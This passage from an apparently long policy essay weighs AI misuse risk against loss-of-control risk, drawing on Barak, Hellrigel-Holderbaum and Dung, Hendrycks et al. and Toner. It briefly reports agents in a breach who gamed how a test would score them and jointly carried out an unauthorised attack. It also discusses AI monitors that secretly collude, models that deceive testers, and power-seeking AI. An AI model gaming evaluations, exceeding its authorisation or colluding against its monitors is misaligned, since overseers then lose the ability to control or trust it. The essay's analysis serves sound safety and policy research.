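Breakthrough Journal published a similar argument by two writers who have spent much of their careers challenging environmental predictions of catastrophe, and who claim no special knowledge of AI. They accept that AI could help cause terrible disasters, but think the debate has paid too much attention to extinction and too little to what people will do with the technology. They say a 2025 RAND study ruled out extinction by nuclear war because there are too few working warheads, although such a war could kill hundreds of millions of people or more. They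 reply that extinction is plainly the wrong standard for AI safety. The arithmetic partly supports them. A 1 percent chance of a war that kills a billion people means 10 million expected deaths, compared with about 8 million for the invented 0.1 percent chance of extinction.

The two writers also argue that every prominent incident has involved models in training or in tests designed to find their limits, and that there is no clear evidence of dangerous misalignment in commercial models with reasonable safeguards. That is more reassuring for customers than for people worried about racing, because developers run their newest models internally before those safeguards are in place.

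Putting proven harms first works well if the chance of extinction is tiny. It keeps governments from spending heavily on imaginary dangers. It also respects the principle, which Narayanan and Kapoor think essential to liberal democracy, that the state should not restrict freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Precaution has restricted useful technology before. The US government once restricted encryption software because criminals might use it, and encryption later became the basis of online banking and commerce.

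The position does badly if Hubinger is right, because a policy of waiting for proof can't respond to a disaster that happens only once. Under Narayanan and Kapoor's own definition, a speculative risk can still be large. Someone who sees an even chance that the risk is zero and an even chance that it is 10 percent should act as though it were 5 percent, at least until research gives a better answer. Astronomers could determine years before 2032 whether the asteroid would hit Earth, but nobody knows whether research on misalignment will finish in time, and a system that could deceive its testers would make that research take longer.

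Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to fund research on risks, monitor how people use AI and prepare for shocks rather than simply wait. They consider inequality, job losses and the erosion of democracy far more important than catastrophic misalignment if AI develops as they expect. The grid includes those harms only if somebody intends them or they leave people unable to correct the systems they rely on.

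### Bounded misalignment and a mixture of failures

Boaz Barak takes misalignment more seriously than Narayanan and Kapoor do, but thinks its current form is limited. In his July 2026 post on Windows on Theory, he calls it "bounded misalignment". When a model fails at a task, the failure is usually related to the task. The model may follow the letter of an instruction but ignore its purpose, or break an obvious rule to get the task done. It generally does not pretend to do the task while secretly pursuing an unrelated aim.

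If Barak is right, developers can use AI systems to watch other AI systems. To take an invented example, if three monitors each miss 10 percent of violations and fail independently, all three will miss the same violation only 0.1 percent of the time. Adding monitors does not help if they secretly cooperate with the system they watch. Barak adds that if misalignment is bounded, a stronger model can monitor a weaker one, because the stronger model is no less trustworthy.

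The July breach of Hugging Face is mixed evidence for this view. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test would score them, which was closely connected to their task. But hundreds of them cooperated in an attack that nobody had authorised, so a shared aim can be enough for agents to act together even if none has a secret plan. Monitors with a different task might still have reported them.

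Barak does not precisely define bounded misalignment or try to prove that it is the main kind in current models. He accepts that scheming could emerge in more capable models, although he expects careful monitoring to reveal it. He also says that bounded misalignment could do extreme harm in important settings, especially where AI helps to build its successors. In that case he expects misalignment to grow or shrink over time, because staying constant would be an unlikely coincidence. If each generation had 10 percent more misalignment than the one before, the twentieth would have almost seven times as much as the original model, while 10 percent less each time would leave about an eighth. Barak is optimistic that developers can make misalignment shrink, but says this remains to be seen.

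Barak guesses that if AI turns out badly, the cause will be a "hot mess", a combination of failures with no single event to blame. He compares it to the First World War, which no country intended to become a four-year global conflict. A terrorist attack, a safety incident, mass unemployment and distrust between governments might each be survivable but together lead to catastrophe.

The grid simply adds the two risks together, so it leaves out any extra harm that occurs when both events happen. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance of a serious AI-enabled attack and a 10 percent chance of a serious loss-of-control incident, and that if both happen, the panic leads to a war that kills 100 million people. If the events are independent, the chance of both is 1 percent and the war adds 1 million expected deaths. If an attack triples the chance of an incident, perhaps because governments rush AI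 development into secret programmes, the war adds 3 million. A strategy that raises both risks a little could then be worse than one that raises only one of them a lot.

Barak guesses only which disaster is most likely if things go badly, and a less likely one could matter more. Suppose that 80 percent of bad outcomes are a mixture of failures that kills 100 million people, and 5 percent are extinction, which would kill about 8 billion. The mixture then accounts for 80 million expected deaths per bad outcome, and extinction for 400 million. Barak does not rule out a gradual takeover by misaligned AI, so even if he is right about the most likely disaster, a government could still have reason to spend more on preventing such a takeover.

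## Measures that lower one risk and raise the other

A government can start with measures that lower both misuse risk and loss-of-control risk, even if it doesn't know which is larger. It has to weigh the two only when a measure that lowers one raises the other. These conflicts arise over how fast to build AI, who should have access to it, and how obedient it should be.

### Measures that lower both risks

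*Misalignment or misuse?*, a 2025 paper by Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Leonard Dung, calls measures that lower both risks "uniform improvements". Most of its examples are rules for companies, such as outside risk assessments before a release, identity checks on cloud-computing customers, and clearer liability for harm. People disagree about how much each would help, but even if a measure greatly reduced one risk, there is no clear reason to expect it to increase the other.

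Security for model weights belongs on the list because a stolen model raises both risks. The thief gets a copy without the provider's filters, and the developer can't correct that copy or switch it off. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a scale of five security levels, the highest of which would withstand the most determined operations by a well-resourced state. They put AI companies at level two or three in 2025 and doubt that a few months of quick fixes could raise any of them to level four.

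Outside audits help with both risks because they can find dangerous abilities, such as breaking into a power company's network, that criminals could exploit or the model could use on its own. *Misalignment or misuse?* recommends testing for misuse by a model's designers and by people who steal it, as well as by ordinary users. An audit lowers either risk only if the developer will hold back a model that fails.

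Monitoring can catch a malicious customer or an agent that exceeds its instructions. It also deters people in a way that refusals don't. In a Windows on Theory post, Boaz Barak imagines a North Korean intelligence officer deciding whether to use an American model for an illegal operation. The officer may as well try if the worst outcome is a refusal, but if the provider might detect the attempt, he could lose the whole operation and perhaps his life.

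Monitoring reduces users' privacy somewhat, and it fails if a service keeps no record of what they ask. Barak would let AI monitors, but no humans, read the data, under strict rules about what the monitors may report and how long the provider may keep the data. This works only if the monitors don't secretly cooperate with the systems they watch, and it doesn't cover downloaded models.

The table compares these measures with others that may raise one of the risks. The entries are judgements based on the arguments in this section, because nobody has measured the effects.

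| Measure | Effect on misuse | Effect on loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting model weights from theft | Lower: criminals and hostile states get fewer copies | Lower: fewer copies run beyond the developer's reach |
| Outside audits before release | Lower, if developers hold back models that fail | Lower, on the same condition |
| Monitoring hosted models | Lower: attackers risk discovery | Lower: staff can stop an agent that exceeds its limits |
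| Racing ahead of a less trusted rival | Lower only if the rival would have won and abused its power; otherwise higher | Higher: less time for safety work |
| Threatening to sabotage rivals' most advanced projects | Unclear | Unclear: more time for safety work, but states may train AI to fight one another |
| Keeping the strongest models from the public | Lower from outsiders, higher from the people who hold the models | Lower with fewer developers, but failures may go unnoticed |
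| Publishing model weights | Higher from outsiders, lower from a powerful few | Unclear: more outside research, but copies that nobody can recall |
| Training models to follow instructions | Higher, unless the models also refuse harmful ones | Lower |
| Making models behave reliably in unusual conditions | Lower | Lower if a model's goals are right, higher if they are wrong |

### Racing to keep AI out of worse hands

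*The cruel trade-off between AI misuse and AI x-risk concerns* describes in five steps how fear of misuse can lead a developer to race. Its author, who posts as simeon_c, wrote it quickly in April 2023 and took no position on which risk is greater.

1. Whoever controls AGI will have unprecedented power over everyone else, so an owner with bad intentions would be disastrous.
2. Before then, weaker systems may let many people kill on a huge scale. Only a powerful "defensive AGI", working through deterrence and surveillance, could stop them.
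3. Developers struggle to stop users from getting round a model's safety rules, so it is safer to reach AGI with as few public releases as possible.
4. Our organisation is more responsible than its rivals.
5. We should therefore develop AI as fast as possible internally and release only what we need to raise money.

Simeon adds that this raises the risk of accidents, which here include loss of control. A hurried developer patches problems in the easiest way that works, learns little about what happens inside its models, and tests less for deception.

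Step 1 is doubtful if the race is close. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine AI progressing through numbered levels. A system at level 30 might let its owner dominate a rival at level 15, but not necessarily one at level 29. Turning better AI into military strength may also require large numbers of weapons, which take time to build. If AI began to improve itself very quickly, a small lead could become a large one, but developers would also be more likely to lose control, and if they did, no one would hold the advantage.

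Barak gives some support to step 2. If more computing power produces more intelligence, and well-meaning actors have far more computing power than attackers, defenders should win in many settings. But this requires only that defenders have a lead over terrorists, not over another leading laboratory. A system that protected the world by watching everyone would also be a dangerous tool in its owner's hands, so step 2 would make the danger in step 1 worse.

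Step 3 is right that fewer releases give outsiders fewer chances to misuse a model. But Barak points out that failures are more likely to go unnoticed inside a closed organisation than in a product that millions of people use and independent researchers can examine. Racing in private therefore adds to loss-of-control risk both because the developer has less time and because fewer outsiders can find its mistakes.

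Step 4 is the weakest. Every developer can believe it, though at most one can be the most responsible, and if they all believe it, they all race. *Misalignment or misuse?* argues that plausibly no human can be trusted with the power that control of AGI would bring. Even a trustworthy developer may later change leaders, or a government may take over its work.

Simeon also claims that preventing misuse takes much less engineering than preventing accidents, because a developer can control misuse by restricting access. This is plausible for a model that only a few vetted people can use, but much less so for a public service. Step 3 itself assumes that keeping users within the rules is hard, and Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung write that no laboratory has managed to prevent misuse of its models despite extensive efforts. Restricting access also requires a large engineering project to keep state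 hackers out, and it doesn't prevent misuse by the model's owners.

A developer that accepts a serious risk of AI takeover may still find the argument tempting. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, explained why in the comments on the post. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is substantial but comes mostly from what other developers do. One developer might conclude that going faster adds 0.03 percentage points to the risk for every percentage point it adds to its own share of the future. At that rate, gaining 10 points would add 0.3 points of risk, or 24 million expected deaths if the catastrophe killed all 8 billion people. The developer might still think the gain was worth it.

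Christiano did not think society should accept such a bargain. He wanted to keep the risk of AI takeover below 1 percent, though he had not thought much about the exact figure. He argued that telling developers a race is suicidal won't persuade those who put the risk at 10 percent, but that the public has good reason to forbid a private company from taking even a much smaller risk.

The conflict over speed would disappear if a developer could slow down without giving the lead to a rival it distrusts. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum propose enforceable international agreements that would leave developers worse off if they broke the safety rules than if they followed them, so careful developers would have the competitive advantage. This needs verification to show whether a rival is complying, and enforcement to penalize cheating. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum concede that there are few concrete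 proposals for enforcement strong enough to stop a state that expects AGI to bring it dominance.

Barak thinks a verified pause should be an option but sees several ways it could go wrong. If companies stopped training new models but kept selling existing ones, they might compete even harder for customers before the pause ended. Developers might also disguise training as ordinary use of a model. Inspections intrusive enough to prevent this could give inspectors a great deal of power.

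In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose deterrence, in which a state that tried to build superintelligence would expect its rivals to wreck the project through sabotage, cyberattacks or, as a last resort, missiles. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this could give safety researchers more time, but only temporarily. Better algorithms and chips would eventually allow dangerous development without large data centres that rivals can find and attack. If projects became hard to hack before then, only missiles would remain, and a government might fire at a data centre because it had misjudged what was inside. States might also train their AI to prevail over rivals, which could encourage the AI to seek power.

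### Restricting who can use AI

Barak places responses to AI on an axis from control to distribution. Control means limiting the best models to governments and trusted organisations, and restricting open models and information about AI research. Distribution means making AI widely available and requiring governments and laboratories to disclose how they use it. Control gives attackers fewer tools but concentrates power among those who keep access. Barak thinks neither extreme would work well and wants narrow restrictions aimed at specific, measurable risks.

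Hendrycks and colleagues make a stronger case for restricting the spread of AI. They argue that the decision to spread a technology with both peaceful and harmful uses should depend on whether it helps attackers or defenders more. They fear that the spread of AI systems with the skills of a hacker or a virologist would "lower barriers for rogue actors to cause catastrophe". They propose that governments track advanced chips, developers protect the weights of dangerous models, and technical safeguards make those models less useful for attacks. They also worry that someone might deliberately release "unleashed" agents with nobody in control, so they expect restrictions to lower loss-of-control risk too.

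Their test, applied to Barak's estimates, would favour wide access to AI for cyber defence and temporary restrictions for biology. Much of this disagreement is therefore about facts that may differ between fields, so a single policy for all capable models would probably be wrong for some of them.

Toner accepts most of the reasoning behind nonproliferation. She agrees that AI may soon help people carry out massively harmful attacks, that some people will try, that society is not ready, and that one attack could be catastrophic. Because dangerous abilities keep getting cheaper, she rejects only the conclusion that governments must prevent access indefinitely.

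As an invented example, suppose that reproducing a dangerous model takes 10,000 advanced chips and that this number halves every six months. After five years, it would take about ten chips, which would fit in a private home. Toner makes a similar point about export controls on chips, which can't stop someone from putting eight of them in a basement. But the controls could limit how many developers build the enormous clusters needed to train the most advanced models.

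Toner would accept delays of a year or two in open releases, but she has no good answer if defences are not ready when the delay ends. Hendrycks and colleagues face the same problem once enforcement becomes impractical. The two sides therefore differ mainly on how long restrictions can last without limiting freedom too much. Under either policy, a government would still have to strengthen its defences while the restrictions last.

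She also suspects that some people who cite misuse to argue for nonproliferation are at least as worried about AI takeover. They may think takeover sounds "wacky" and stopping terrorists sounds respectable. When she questions them, many turn out to want only short delays, because they expect AI to advance so quickly that longer ones wouldn't matter. She calls misuse "a fig leaf for their real concerns" and says using it this way makes them less credible. She exempts Hendrycks and colleagues, who say explicitly that their restrictions are meant to prevent misuse and should last indefinitely.

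Toner's evidence is her own conversations, so it doesn't show how common the practice is. But if she is right, public debate may link open models to misuse more closely than the people taking part in it do. A restriction's value also depends on which risk it is meant to lower. A two-year delay in publishing weights can't permanently keep a dangerous skill from terrorists, but it might be long enough to help get through a short and very dangerous period of AI development. Toner is less confident that society could adapt to takeover risks as it has adapted to misuse of earlier technologies.

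Much of the conflict over access would disappear if the public could use strong models under close monitoring. Barak argues that a developer confident enough to use a model for national security or for training its successor should also be able to make it safe enough to sell. That doesn't necessarily follow, because a billion customers will include people who want to misuse the model, while a vetted staff probably won't. His case is stronger if developers restrict only a few dangerous skills and let the public use the rest.

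Giving the government's watchdogs strong models, as Barak wants, would also help. An AI inspector could examine more secret material than a human one, because officials could erase its memory afterwards. These measures would limit the power of whoever holds the most advanced systems without helping attackers much.

None of this works for published weights, because nobody can monitor how they are used. *Misalignment or misuse?* treats the overall effect of publishing them as uncertain. Publication helps both attackers and safety researchers, and it keeps powerful AI from belonging only to a few. Delaying publication eases the conflict if defenders use the time, but once the weights are public, the only remaining protection is society's ability to withstand attacks.

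### An obedient system in the wrong hands

Aligning AI could lower the risk of losing control but raise the risk of misuse, even if every developer were careful and every model stayed on its owner's servers. *Misalignment or misuse?* presents this as a possible dilemma. A misaligned superhuman AI system may take control from people, but if the system is aligned in the narrow sense of trying to do what its designers or users want, some people may use it to take control from everyone else.

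The first half of the dilemma depends on the idea that power is useful for almost any goal, so a capable system whose goals differ from ours would have a reason to seek it. One objection is that more specialised behaviour might serve the system's goals better. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that a sufficiently capable system could both specialise and seek power, much as people drink water and also look after their health in other ways. Another objection is that AI may act on a collection of habits rather than plan towards one final goal. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung respond that training may also reward power-seeking habits. They consider the danger credible but not proven.

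The more reliably an AI system follows its owner, the more a malicious owner can do with it. This argument depends on the idea that people need a reliable system for a large-scale takeover. A dictator can't carry out a long plan with AI that keeps pursuing something else.

Reducing loss-of-control risk through alignment does not have to raise misuse risk, because a system can be aligned with more people or fewer, and more or less closely. If its goals took account of everyone's interests, it would not help one person subjugate the rest. Its alignment could also be static, meaning its goals match its owner's at one time, or dynamic, meaning they change whenever the owner's do. Dynamic alignment is more useful to someone who seizes the system or changes plans halfway. Static alignment makes such misuse harder, but it becomes misalignment if people later want something else.

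Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung then consider how this applies to particular alignment techniques. The most familiar are forms of learning from feedback, in which people or another AI model rate a system's answers and training favours the better ones. Companies use these techniques to make models helpful, honest and harmless. Helpfulness and honesty also make a model more useful to an attacker, because it tries harder and answers more accurately. Harmlessness counteracts this, but a tiny amount of further training can remove it. Anthropic researchers who developed a version with AI-generated ratings acknowledged that it also makes harmful systems easier to train.

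Another technique, representation engineering, finds patterns inside a model that correspond to qualities such as honesty, and strengthens or weakens them. The same method can make a model more honest or more deceptive. It requires access to the model's internal workings, so the people who could misuse it are mainly the model's designers and anyone who steals or downloads its weights.

The conflict is clearest with corrigibility, which means that a system lets people correct or redirect it. Corrigibility is one of the most direct protections against loss of control, but a system that accepts any correction from whoever is in charge will also accept a terrible new goal from them.

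The argument is convincing about the direction of the effect but gives no estimate of its size. It covers a few techniques, and Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call their conclusion speculative. Even companies with no concern for safety would train models to follow instructions, because customers pay for models that do what they ask. Extra spending on alignment research may therefore add less to misuse risk than the argument suggests. Even if it adds a good deal, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung do not think developers should give up on alignment.

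Robustness research seems a promising way to ease the conflict between preventing misuse and preventing loss of control. It aims to make a system behave reliably in conditions that differ from its training, including when someone is trying to trick it. A model that has learned to refuse dangerous requests would then keep refusing them, so robustness could prevent some misuse without making the model more obedient. But a perfectly robust system would be hard to redirect if its goals were wrong from the start.

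They also suggest methods that limit the harm an untrustworthy system can do, and a research programme they call "worst-case AI safety", which would look for ways to prevent AI takeover without giving anyone detailed control over a system's behaviour.

Simeon's comments under the 2023 post suggest that the conflict will get worse as alignment improves. Simeon worried more about accidents than misuse and thought that solving accidents would also solve misuse until AGI arrives. But misuse would become a major worry again once developers had built aligned AGI.

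The conflict would disappear if people could correct an AI system but no single person or group could turn it against everyone else. For example, changing the system's goals might require the consent of several independent institutions, so that neither its developer nor a government could do it alone. This rule would somewhat slow the response to an emergency, when the institutions might need to agree within minutes. It would also work only while the weights stayed secure, because anyone with a copy could retrain the system without consent.
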